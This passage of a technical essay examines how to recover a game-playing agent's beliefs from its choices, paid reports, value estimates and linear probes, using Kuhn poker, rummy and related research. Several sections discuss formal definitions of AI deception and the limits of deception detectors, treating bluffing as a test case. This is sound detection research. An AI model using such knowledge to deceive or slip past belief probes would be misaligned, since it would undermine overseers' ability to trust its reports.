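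Memory could solve this. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents playing long sessions of Texas hold'em developed sophisticated models of their opponents only when they had persistent memory. A simpler solution is to train the agent against several types of opponent, with a label in the input identifying each one. The labels must be reliable, and the types should differ only in how often they fold. If frequent callers also hold better cards when they call, or play worse afterwards, the agent's chance of winning changes along with its fold equity.

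Hurwitz and Marwala trained one agent against three opponents that never folded, and trained other agents against one another. If fold equity were the only difference, the agents trained against one another should have played more poor hands, because their opponents could fold. Instead, they folded poor hands more often. But the opponents that never folded also chose their cards at random, so a poor hand probably won more tricks against them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against bluffing.

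### Defining belief by behaviour

These tests treat changes in behaviour as evidence of what an agent believes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) instead defines belief by such changes. It uses structural causal games, diagrams whose arrows show what influences each chance event, decision and payoff. Under its definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false.

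In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It sees its own type and either defends or retreats. A target sees that choice, but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The target gains by attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller gets two points if the target doesn't attack, and one point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

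In the equilibrium considered, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller gets two points by defending and one by retreating. The target would attack if it observed weakness and hold off if it observed strength. Because it leaves the weak signaller alone, by the definition it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

In Kuhn poker, the definition gives the lookup table and the bluffing policy the same belief, that the card is a jack, because it defines belief entirely by behaviour and both bet differently with a jack than with a king. It also cannot distinguish "my card is a jack" from "my card is the lowest", because the two are true in exactly the same deals. Adding a ten to the deck would separate them, but the agent would have to train with the new deck.

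The definition leaves belief undetermined whenever the agent would do the same thing either way. A second player who holds the king and faces a bet always calls, whether the opponent has the jack or the queen, so it counts as believing neither, however accurate its internal estimate may be. Mixed actions cause a different problem. A second player with the queen would always call if it saw a jack and always fold if it saw a king, but in equilibrium it calls one time in three, which matches neither case. Judging each hand separately makes its belief change with the random draw that selects the action, even though the probability of facing a jack stays at 1/4.

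A poker network also usually has no input for the opponent's hidden card, so the counterfactual question of what it would do if it saw that card is about a different network, or about how this one would change with more training. Sahbane and colleagues accept this dependence on adaptation. They follow *Discovering Agents* (2022) in defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their games are small enough that they can test every possible deal. For a frozen network, a definition based on adaptation partly describes the training process that produced it.

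The signaller in their own example observes its type directly but always defends, so under their definition of belief it has no belief about whether it is weak or strong. It still counts as deceiving the target, because their definition of deception requires only that the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision and that the target holds a false belief the signaller does not share. A bluff as defined here also requires the state guiding the action to correctly represent the weakness. If the target could never attack, a signaller that adapted would defend when strong and retreat when weak, and would then count as knowing its type under their definition of belief. Sahbane and colleagues use the same change to test whether the signaller intended to prevent the attack. A frozen signaller with no input for the change would keep defending whether it was weak or strong.

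## Can a policy's beliefs be recovered from its choices or reports?

Most of the tests so far have a yes-or-no result, such as whether the agent bets a weak hand. If an experimenter can vary the price of an action, the highest price the agent will pay can also give a numerical estimate of the chance of winning that it acts on. Economists get similar estimates from people by asking them for probabilities and paying them for accuracy. Both methods rest on assumptions that a trained network may not satisfy.

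### Reading an estimate from the price of a call

The threshold for a profitable closing call, used in the previous section, follows from what the caller can win and lose. With $P$ chips in the pot and a bet of $B$ from the opponent, a caller who wins gains $P+B$ chips, and a caller who loses is down $B$. If the chance of winning is $w$, calling earns more than folding when

$$w(P+B) - (1-w)B > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > \frac{B}{P+2B}$$

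With a pot of 100 chips, the thresholds are as follows.

| Bet | Chance of winning needed to call |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 17% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 48% |

An agent that calls bets of up to 50 chips and folds to anything larger is acting as if it wins 25% of the time. If it calls 50 and folds to 100, but sees no bet in between, its implied estimate is between 25% and 33%. A trained policy may also shift gradually from calling to folding as the bet grows. The analyst then has to make an assumption about that shift, such as that the agent calls half the time when the two actions seem equally good.

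The chance of winning needed to justify a call never reaches one half, because the caller risks no more than the opponent has just put in. An agent that acts on a 60% chance of winning will therefore call every bet, as will one that acts on certainty. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to add a fee for calling. For example, a non-refundable fee of 100 chips on top of a 50-chip call raises the threshold from 25% to 75%.

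Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the same method in a medical setting. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter sets the probability of the condition, tells the agent, and varies it until the agent switches treatments. At that point the two treatments must have equal expected payoffs, which gives an equation for the agent's estimates of their effects. The payoffs stay fixed in this setup, whereas changing the bet size in poker varies them.

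### When the bet size is evidence

The calculation assumes that $w$ stays the same as the bet grows. In ordinary poker the opponent picks the bet size, so the size is evidence about the opponent's hand.

Suppose an agent's hand can beat only a bluff, and it estimates that 40% of this opponent's half-pot bets are bluffs, but only 20% of the pot-sized ones. Calling breaks even if 25% of half-pot bets or 33% of pot-sized bets are bluffs, so the agent calls the half-pot bet and folds to the pot-sized one. An analyst who assumes the agent uses one estimate for both bet sizes will wrongly conclude that it lies between 25% and 33%.

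An agent's beliefs are even harder to recover from its choices when its opponent is skilled. In equilibrium, the share of bluffs among bets of size $B$ into a pot of $P$ is $B/(P+2B)$, which is just enough to leave the caller indifferent. A quarter of half-pot bets are then bluffs, and a third of pot-sized bets. An agent with exactly correct beliefs earns the same on average by calling or folding at every size, so any choice is consistent with those beliefs and an observer can't infer them from what it does.

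Drawing the bet size at random solves this, provided the opponent commits to betting before the draw. The size then carries no information about the hand, and one value of $w$ applies to all sizes. If the opponent sees the size before deciding whether to bet, it can bluff more often at some sizes than at others, so the size is again evidence about the hand even though it was drawn at random.

The agent must also have learned that the sizes are random. This raises the same problems as the forced-call rule, because a frozen network won't have learned about the change and retraining produces a different agent. A lookup table trained on random sizes would also switch at the profitable size. The switch point gives the estimate that would justify the agent's choices, but that estimate may not exist inside the agent.

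### Different beliefs and goals, same choices

Even with random sizes, the switch point depends on what the agent wants. Suppose one agent weighs won and lost chips equally and believes it wins one time in four. A more cautious agent believes it wins one time in three, but counts each lost chip as one and a half. The first agent calls when $(P+B)/4 > 3B/4$, and the cautious agent calls when $(P+B)/3 > 1.5 \times 2B/3$. Both conditions reduce to $P > 2B$, so both agents call exactly when the bet is less than half the pot, and no combination of pot and bet can distinguish them.

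A wager with known odds would tell the two agents apart. If a public coin toss decided the hand, the cautious agent would fold to bets of more than twice the pot, while the other would call a bet of any size. The experimenter could measure the agent's caution from these choices and then correct for it in poker, as long as the agent understands the coin toss and is equally cautious in both settings.

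Knowing that a poker network was rewarded for winning chips doesn't establish what it pursues. Levine points out that an agent often doesn't adopt its training reward as its effective goal, especially in an environment unlike the one it trained in, and that behaviour alone can't reveal both its goal and its model without further assumptions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the problem as a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which the beliefs and desires are both unknown and the observer has only the actions to go on.

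In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe an observer who explains a system by supposing that it believes it is in a certain environment and acts to make a certain event as likely as possible. They combine the supposed environment and the event into one mathematical object because the two can't easily be separated. Most systems are optimal for many such objects, and every system is optimal for at least one, even if it is only a trivial one, such as an environment where success is equally likely whatever the system does.

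Their other result, which matters more for bluffing, is that when memory is unlimited, a policy is uniquely best under some attribution of belief and goal exactly when it is deterministic. A policy that bets the jack one time in three is not deterministic, so in this framework no belief and goal could make it uniquely best. That fits Kuhn poker, where correct beliefs don't determine how often to bet the jack.

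Strong assumptions make inference from behaviour easier. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists those under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal: the agent sees everything, maximises perfectly and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design the environments. Poker violates the first assumption because players cannot see each other's cards. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer desires, beliefs and goals from the paths of simulated agents, using a simulator that supplies the correct answers for all three. These agents follow nearly shortest paths to their goals. The inferred beliefs can be checked against the simulator's answers, but the paper does not claim that behaviour alone would identify them.

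### What the general theorems recover

Several recent theorems show how to extract a model of the world from an agent's behaviour when the goal is fixed and the agent is assumed to be competent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input, such as "reach this state, then that one". They define a world model as the probability that each action leads from each state to each other state.

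An agent's choice between two goals can reveal one of these probabilities. Both goals require it to return to a certain state many times and take a certain action there. Under one goal the action must lead to a chosen next state at most $k$ times, and under the other more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal. If the true probability is 0.3 and there are 100 tries, a competent agent should commit to "at most $k$" when $k$ is well above 30 and to "more than $k$" when it is well below. Varying $k$, which serves the same purpose as varying the size of a bet, shows where the agent switches, and dividing that value by the number of tries gives an estimate of the probability.

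Let $p$ be the true probability, $n$ the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence the agent can handle, and $\delta$ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The recovered probability $\hat p$ then satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.3$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of the method worked even though the agents failed some goals completely. Its average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

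This theorem doesn't directly apply to a poker network. It assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. It also requires an agent that accepts new goals. DeepNash learned only to win, so nobody can instruct it to lose exactly three Scouts. Finally, the theorem concerns a world model, which describes how states change, whereas a belief state describes which state the agent is in now. The cards in Kuhn poker don't change after the deal, so a perfect model of their transitions wouldn't reveal who holds the king.

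The theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. This version could be used to detect a misjudgement, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is in doubt for a policy with no belief module.

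*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't see the full state. The agent's failure rate must stay below one half, because an agent allowed to fail more often could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin.

The extension holds even if all states look identical to the agent. The goals refer to the true hidden states, and after its opening move the agent can satisfy them as well as any other agent by moving at random, since it will eventually pass through the required state as often as it needs to. Only the opening move requires knowledge, and that knowledge is about the transition probability. The agent never needs a belief about which state it is in, and it may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. So although the theorem covers settings with hidden information,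 it does not extract a belief about the hidden facts. If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world, and Cifuentes leaves open what could still be recovered. A penalty for taking too long might also break the result.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) addresses the related problem of predicting what an agent will do under new rules. It assumes that an internal causal model guides the agent, that the agent chooses what is best according to that model, and that the model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment, a condition the paper calls *grounding*. It defines a belief as any probability that can be derived from the model.

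Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also influences the outcome. In training, the first treatment succeeds for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. They construct two models that agree on all the training data, including how outcomes correlate with blood pressure. Suppose patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the improved level. Under one model, the success rates become 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, so the second is better. Under the other, they become 80% and 40%, so the first is better. However much training behaviour an observer has seen, they can't predict which treatment the system will choose for patients on the drug.

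An observer can sometimes use a system's behaviour to rule out a decision. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this, which tends to hold when the newly imposed circumstances were already common in training. In the example, the system's preference for the second treatment could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

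Removing the option to fold is the same kind of change, and a policy's play in the ordinary game does not necessarily determine how it would respond. This theorem allows for hidden variables, but its grounding assumption excludes the case of most interest here, in which a player is wrong about what its bets lead to. For example, a player may be certain that every card it reads as a king is a king when some of those cards are jacks.

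In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that when an agent isn't competent, observing its policy is "not sufficient" to identify the model behind it. For any set of goals on which the agent falls short of a given standard, one can construct a different model of the environment in which the same policy meets the standard, and which gets at least one transition probability wrong by a definite amount. For example, a poker agent that loses chips with weak hands might be playing badly with a correct view of the cards or playing well with a mistaken one.

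As a remedy, Lu and colleagues certify individual transitions in a model, keeping only those on which the agent demonstrably does well. In a maze of 625 states, agents planned routes from an incomplete model. They took nearly optimal routes when the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the researchers placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the uncertified parts, because poor performance there could come from bad planning or from a bad model. Certification also requires the true transition probabilities to check the model against, and it assumes a deterministic agent that fully observes its environment.

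An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains, comes closest to covering the closing call. It concerns an agent that makes a decision under many alterations of its environment, some of which hide observations from it, and is always told which alteration applies. If the agent does well under all of them, its choices determine a causal model of everything that affects its payoff. The theorem requires that the decision not influence those causes. A closing call meets this condition because it doesn't change anyone's cards, but a bluff fails it because its purpose is to change what the opponent does. Levine notes that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

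| Result | What behaviour determines | Does it cover hidden information? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richens and Everitt, as told by Levine | A causal model of what affects the payoff | Yes, if the agent knows which alteration applies and its decision leaves the causes alone |
| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities | No |
| Cifuentes | Transition probabilities | Yes, if the goals refer to the true hidden states |
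| Bellot and colleagues | Which decisions can be ruled out in a changed environment | Yes, if the agent has a model that is right about its training environment |
| Lu and colleagues | Transition probabilities, only where the agent is certified | No |

None of these results includes an opponent who adapts. One could treat an opponent with a fixed policy as part of the environment, but opponents in self-play keep changing while the agent learns.

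### Paying for an honest report

Asking the agent avoids some of these difficulties. Suppose an agent holds the queen in Kuhn poker and faces a bet, and the experimenter offers it a ticket that pays one chip if the opponent has the jack. An agent that acts on a probability of 1/4 should buy the ticket for anything under a quarter of a chip and refuse to pay more. Unlike the payoff of a call, the ticket's payoff depends only on the hidden card, and the opponent need not know about the ticket. The price the agent will pay still depends on its attitude to risk. A cautious player who has called might overpay for a ticket on the king to insure against losing the hand.

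A *scoring rule* gets the number in one step. The agent reports a probability $q$ that the opponent has the jack, and receives $1-(1-q)^2$ if the opponent does and $1-q^2$ if not. If its actual estimate is $p$, its expected score is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

which is highest at $q = p$. With $p = 1/4$, the honest report earns 0.8125 on average, and reporting either 0 or 1/2 earns 0.75. A rule with this property is *proper*. Not every sensible-looking rule has it. If the agent simply received $q$ when the opponent has the jack and $1-q$ otherwise, an agent with an estimate of 1/4 would do best to report 0.

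Economists have used such rules with people, whose reports don't always match their play. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002), Nyarko and Schotter had people play a small game repeatedly and state their beliefs about the opponent's next move. The stated beliefs differed greatly from beliefs calculated from the opponent's past moves, but they explained the players' choices better. Asking worked here, while inferring the beliefs from the history of play would have misled an analyst.

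Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found the opposite in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008). Their subjects played 14 games with three actions per player. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing actions. Asking for their beliefs apparently prompted reasoning that they did not use when choosing.

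### Training a network to report

A person can respond to the scoring rule as soon as they hear it, but a frozen poker network has no way to process the rule and no output for reporting a belief, so someone has to add that output and train it.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained agents to search a grid for objects while seeing only the squares around them. Each agent had an extra output, or *head*, trained alongside the policy to report a probability for each possible location of each object. When an agent reached an intermediate target, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would swap places, sometimes out of its sight. The reported locations changed if the agent could see the swap. If it couldn't, it reported the false belief that the objects were still in their old places, and it chose its next move as if they hadn't moved.

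The agents' reports did not influence their actions. Both came from the same internal memory, and Rabinowitz and colleagues say that the reported beliefs are "not *causal*" to the policy. Removing the reporting head from a trained agent would not change its path through the grid. But the agents were also trained to make these reports, which may have shaped the memory their policy used. Some of the information about object locations may be in that memory because of this training.

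Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a separate observer network to predict the agents' reports from their movements. It learned that agents with a narrow view were more likely to report false beliefs, although it could barely distinguish agents that saw a seven-by-seven area from those that saw nine by nine. The observer needed the agents' reports as training data, and the researchers doubt the approach will scale to settings where reports are scarce.

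The misreading policy from Kuhn poker, which mistakes one jack in three for a king, shows how a report can mislead. Suppose an engineer adds a head that reports the agent's own card and trains it with a proper scoring rule against the true deal. If the misreading happens only on the path to the action, the head still receives the correct card. It will report a jack while the policy bets as if it held a king, so the misreading will look like a bluff.

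If the misreading happens earlier, the head receives only the faulty reading. Kings outnumber misread jacks three to one, so the best report is a 75% chance of a king and a 25% chance of a jack. This report is well calibrated because the scoring rule has trained the head to allow for the misreading, but the policy never weighs those odds.

In both cases the answer came from the training. Under a proper scoring rule, the best possible report is the true probability given the information that reaches the head, but the policy may not have computed that probability or may not act on it. Freezing the rest of the network while the head trains at least prevents the reporting task from changing the policy. The head is then a probe, the subject of the next section.

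Agents built on language models can answer questions about their beliefs in words, without an added output head. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers actions that contradict an agent's asserted beliefs to be the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. But a poker agent can bluff without contradicting itself, because the rules let it bet with a jack while privately admitting that it holds one.

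### The value estimate as a partial report

Many training methods already give the network an output that resembles a report: the *value estimate*, which predicts how much the agent will win on average from its current position. The network learns this estimate from rewards alone, so nobody has to supply the true card.

In Kuhn poker at $a = 1/3$, the first player's jack is worth −1 against an equilibrium opponent. A king always bets. It wins one chip if the opponent has the jack and folds, and an average of 4/3 if the opponent has the queen, who calls one time in three. That makes the king worth 7/6. If the network lumps misread jacks together with kings, its value estimate has to cover the mixture:

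$$\frac34 \times \frac76 + \frac14 \times (-1) = \frac58$$

A jack should therefore have a value estimate of −1 if the network distinguishes it from a king, and 5/8 if the network misread that jack as a king during training. The kings provide a second check, because misreading jacks as kings lowers the kings' estimates from 7/6 to 5/8. No record of play can distinguish the bluffing policy from the misreading policy, but their value estimates would differ on the first misread jack.

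The policy misreads only a third of the jacks, so its average estimate for a jack is 1/3 × 5/8 + 2/3 × (−1), or about −0.46. That average alone might be mistaken for a poorly trained estimate of −1. Detecting the misreading requires looking at individual deals, where the estimates would fall into two groups, at −1 and 5/8.

The check fails if the value estimate and the action are computed from the card separately. Some designs use a separate value network, which could value the jack at −1 while the policy network misreads the card. Once training ends, the policy doesn't use the value estimate, so a correct estimate doesn't prove that the action came from a correct reading. DQN, the method that Začiragić and colleagues trained on Leduc, instead picks the action with the highest estimated value, so its estimates do guide play.

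A high value estimate for a raise with a weak card is ambiguous, because the raise may be worth that much if opponents fold often. Estimates for closing calls are easier to interpret. A network that correctly estimates the strength of an unpaired 2 of clubs should value a closing call with it below a fold. If the network values the call above the fold and also raises with the same card, a misjudged hand explains the raise better than a bluff does.

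## What does a probe for hidden cards or board state measure?

Probing doesn't change how the agent plays, but a probe's score is hard to interpret because the probe can predict a hidden card well even when the network has not estimated it.

### The procedure

In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play Indian rummy. Two players hold 13 cards each and try to arrange them into sequences and sets. On each turn a player takes either the face-up card on the discard pile or an unseen card from the deck, then discards one. The network chooses its moves without search and has no belief module.

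To probe the network, Mohan froze it and had it play 6,000 games. At every decision, Mohan recorded the 256 activations of the last layer before the outputs, together with the opponent's true hand, which is stored in the simulator but hidden from the network. Mohan then trained a linear probe on 80% of the games to predict from the activations which of the 52 cards the opponent held, and tested it on the rest. Splitting by game matters because successive positions in one game have almost the same hidden hand, so a probe trained on some of them could do well on the others by recognising the game.

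For a single hidden card, a linear probe has the form that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use for predicting parts of speech:

$$q(z \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $z$ is the card. The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per possible card, and $b$ has one constant per card, so each card's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus its constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. A small nonlinear probe adds its own layer between the activations and the scores.

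### Three kinds of target

The agent's own card is part of its input, so a probe will almost certainly find it in the early layers. Finding it near the output is more informative, because it shows that the later layers still carry the card's identity. It doesn't show that the network encodes the card as weak, because in a three-card deck "jack" and "lowest card" are the same label. With a larger deck, one could train a probe to predict hand strength on some ranks and test it on the others. The probe should fail that test if the network has an unrelated code for each rank.

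Other facts follow with certainty from the public record. If a network receives only the list of moves in a board game, those moves and the rules determine what stands on every square, so a perfect probe for the position would score 100%. The network or the probe still has to compute the position from the moves.

The opponent's card is different because even a perfect reasoner can only estimate it. A target can also mix cards that are known for certain with cards that can only be estimated, as in rummy, where Mohan's probe gets one score for both. A card that the opponent took from the discard pile and hasn't thrown away is certainly in their hand, but the cards they drew from the deck must be inferred.

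### The accuracy ceiling

In Kuhn poker, when the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the opponent has the king with probability 3/4 and the jack with probability 1/4. The best guess is always the king, which is right 75% of the time. A probe with 75% accuracy is therefore as accurate as possible, and a higher score over many hands would suggest that the hidden card had leaked into the data.

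But a probe that ignores the activations and always names the king also scores 75%. Accuracy depends only on which card gets the highest probability, so it can't distinguish a correct estimate from a badly overconfident one. A measure that does is *log loss*, the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the probe gave to the card the opponent actually held.

| Probability given to the king | Accuracy | Log loss in bits |
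| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 75% | 0.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.94 |
| 99% | 75% | 1.67 |

The lowest possible loss is 0.81 rather than zero, because the card remains uncertain. If $p$ is the belief state and $q$ the probe's output, the expected loss is

$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A probe's loss is the sum of the entropy of the belief state, which no probe can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief state and the probe's prediction, which is zero only when the two match. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) splits the loss in the same way. In a small game one can calculate the entropy and see how far the probe's loss exceeds it, but in Stratego the entropy is unknown, so one can only compare probes with one another.

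*Calibration* is a useful measure alongside log loss. If a probe is calibrated, then among all the hands where it gives the jack 25%, for example, the opponent holds the jack in about 25%. Calibration shows whether a probe is overconfident, but it isn't enough on its own. At $a = 1/3$ the first player never checks a king, so when the second player holds the queen, a check proves that the first player has the jack. Over all hands in which the second player holds the queen, a probe that always answers "50% jack" is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 1 bit, against 0.54 for the belief state, because it ignores whether the first player bet or checked. Sokota and colleagues accordingly track two measures for their *dou dizhu* belief module, the share of cards it assigns to the right player and the log loss.

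The ceiling on accuracy also depends on the opponent's policy, because that policy affects the belief state. If the opponent bet every jack and every king, the best possible accuracy for a queen facing a bet would drop to 50%. If the opponent never bet a jack, it would rise to 100%. A score that reaches the ceiling against one opponent can therefore fall well below it against another.

### Using the belief state as the target

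Where the belief state can be computed, it is a better target than the dealt card, which is only one random draw from it. Using the belief state avoids penalising a network for lacking information that its observations couldn't provide. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts and Bolland, 2022) studies networks trained to estimate the value of actions. It measures the *mutual information* between a network's memory and the belief state, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

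One can also check whether the decoded estimate changes by the right amount after each new observation. When a player holding the queen sees the opponent bet, the odds that the opponent holds the king rather than the jack should rise from 1:1 to 3:1. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applies this test to language models, including in a version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards. It correlates the change in the logarithm of the decoded odds after each observation with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Correlation ignores scale, so an estimate that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect 1. The paper therefore also reports the slope, which would be 1/2 in that case.

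When a hand has several cards, the belief state assigns probabilities to whole hands, not just to separate cards. If a rummy opponent picks up the seven of hearts, it may complete a run of hearts or a set of sevens. The opponent is then more likely to hold the six of hearts and more likely to hold the seven of clubs, but perhaps not more likely to hold both. A probe with one output per card, such as Mohan's, can't represent this dependence between cards. The *dou dizhu* module can, because it predicts the owner of one card at a time and bases each prediction partly on the earlier ones.

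### When the probe makes the inference

If a probe's output matches the belief state exactly, the network may have computed the probabilities, or it may have only encoded the agent's card and the opponent's bet, with the probe learning what they imply. The probe trains on thousands of hands labeled with the true cards, which is enough data to learn this.

Restricting the probe to a linear form doesn't remove the worry. In Kuhn poker, represent the second player's input by on-off signals, three for its own card and two for the opponent's bet or check. Give each possible opposing card $c$ the score

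$$\log P(\text{opponent's action} \mid c)$$

and subtract a very large number if $c$ is the agent's own card. This is a weighted sum of the signals, and its softmax is Bayes' rule. (An action that the opponent never takes with $c$ also gets a very large negative score.) A linear probe can therefore produce the belief state from a bare copy of the input. It could do so with the lookup table described earlier, given nothing but the label of the row in use, although that table stores action probabilities and contains no estimate of anyone's card.

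In a larger game, a linear probe on the input may be unable to make the inference. In Leduc, what a second-round raise implies about a hidden queen depends on whether the public card is also a queen. If the input encodes the public card and the raise separately, no weighted sum of those signals captures the combination. If a linear probe on the network's activations does capture it, the network has at least combined the signals.

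### The data-processing inequality

It may seem that a network which has learned to read its opponents must contain information about the hidden card that wasn't in its input. It can't. Let $Z$ be the hidden card, $X$ everything the network has received, including what it remembers from earlier in the hand, and $H$ the activations. The network computes $H$ from $X$ alone, so once $X$ is known, $H$ adds nothing about $Z$. One can split the information that the two together carry about $Z$ in two ways:

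$$I(Z;X) + I(Z;H \mid X) = I(Z;H) + I(Z;X \mid H)$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

$$I(Z;H) \le I(Z;X)$$

By the *data-processing inequality*, no layer of a network can hold more information about a hidden card than the network's input does. In Kuhn poker at $a = 1/3$, a player holding the queen has 1 bit of uncertainty about the opponent's card before the first action and 0.54 bits on average after it. The input therefore carries 0.46 bits about the card, which is the most any layer can hold.

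Pimentel and colleagues add that if different inputs always produce different activations, every layer holds the same information as the input, whether or not the network has learned anything from training. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, rather than how much is there.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this idea precise. An encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, yet a reader without the key can use only the plain text. They choose a family $V$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information in $h$ about $z$ as

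$$I_V(h \to z) = H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid h)$$

where each term is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in $V$ can reach, without $h$ and with it. Unlike ordinary information, this quantity can grow from layer to layer, as it does when someone decrypts a message. It is also what a probe's log loss estimates. So when a linear probe reads the opponent's card better from a late layer than from the input, the network hasn't gained information about the card, but it has put the information into a more accessible form.

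### Comparing with the input and the choice

The most direct control is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. If this probe scores as well as the one trained on activations, a simple rule applied to copied input explains the result. Sobotka and colleagues ran this control in games where each player repeatedly picks one of two actions. The raw-input probe came close to the activation probe only in predicting the opponent's strategy, which is nearly the frequency of each past action. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, which require a nonlinear calculation.

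Mohan compared the rummy probe with card counting, which spreads probability evenly over all the cards whose location the agent doesn't know. The probe reached an AUC of 0.744 and card counting 0.710, where AUC is the chance that a card the opponent holds gets a higher score than one the opponent doesn't. The probe's 13 highest-ranked cards included 47% of the opponent's hand, and card counting's included 37%. Mohan takes this as a sign that the network models the opponent's hand beyond what public information can determine.

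The activations can't contain more information about the opponent's hand than the input does, by the data-processing inequality. The input includes a list of the cards the opponent has picked up from the discard pile. Card counting gives a picked-up card no more weight than any other unlocated card, so a linear probe on the raw input could probably beat card counting by copying that list and removing later discards. Without a comparison to such a probe, the result doesn't establish that the network made any inference about the opponent's hand.

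A probe can also infer its target from the agent's choice or the agent's own cards. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for traces of paths not taken in a language model and found that identifying the chosen path could be enough to infer the unchosen one by elimination. Similarly, in Kuhn poker, a probe that reads only the agent's own card can rule out one of the three cards, so the baseline for guessing the opponent's card is 50%, not 33%.

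To control for the network's choice of action, one can train a probe on its output alone. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) argue in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that this probe should use the full set of action scores, not just the chosen action. A network might fold against both a jack and a king but score calling slightly differently in each case, so a probe could recover an estimate of the hidden card from the scores but not from the folds. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a probe on a fully trained language model's last internal state with one on its output scores, using questions the model got wrong. They detected no difference in log loss, although the probes had only 20 training examples per class.

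### Comparing with an untrained network

A network with random weights also combines its inputs nonlinearly, and some of those combinations will happen to help a probe. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone.

A probe can score well even when most of a network's layers are untrained. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language network from 2018, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on its first layer and 96.6% on its second. It scored 96.3% on a version whose layers above the word inputs had random weights, so training those layers raised the score by less than one percentage point. The same control on a poker network would test whether any network of the same shape makes the opponent's card equally easy to read. Even if the trained network scored higher, that would not show that training made the card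 readable because the policy needs it.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe may also memorise. Hewitt and Liang measure this with a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them word by word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

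| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it learns almost any tags it is given. High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the language model had random weights.

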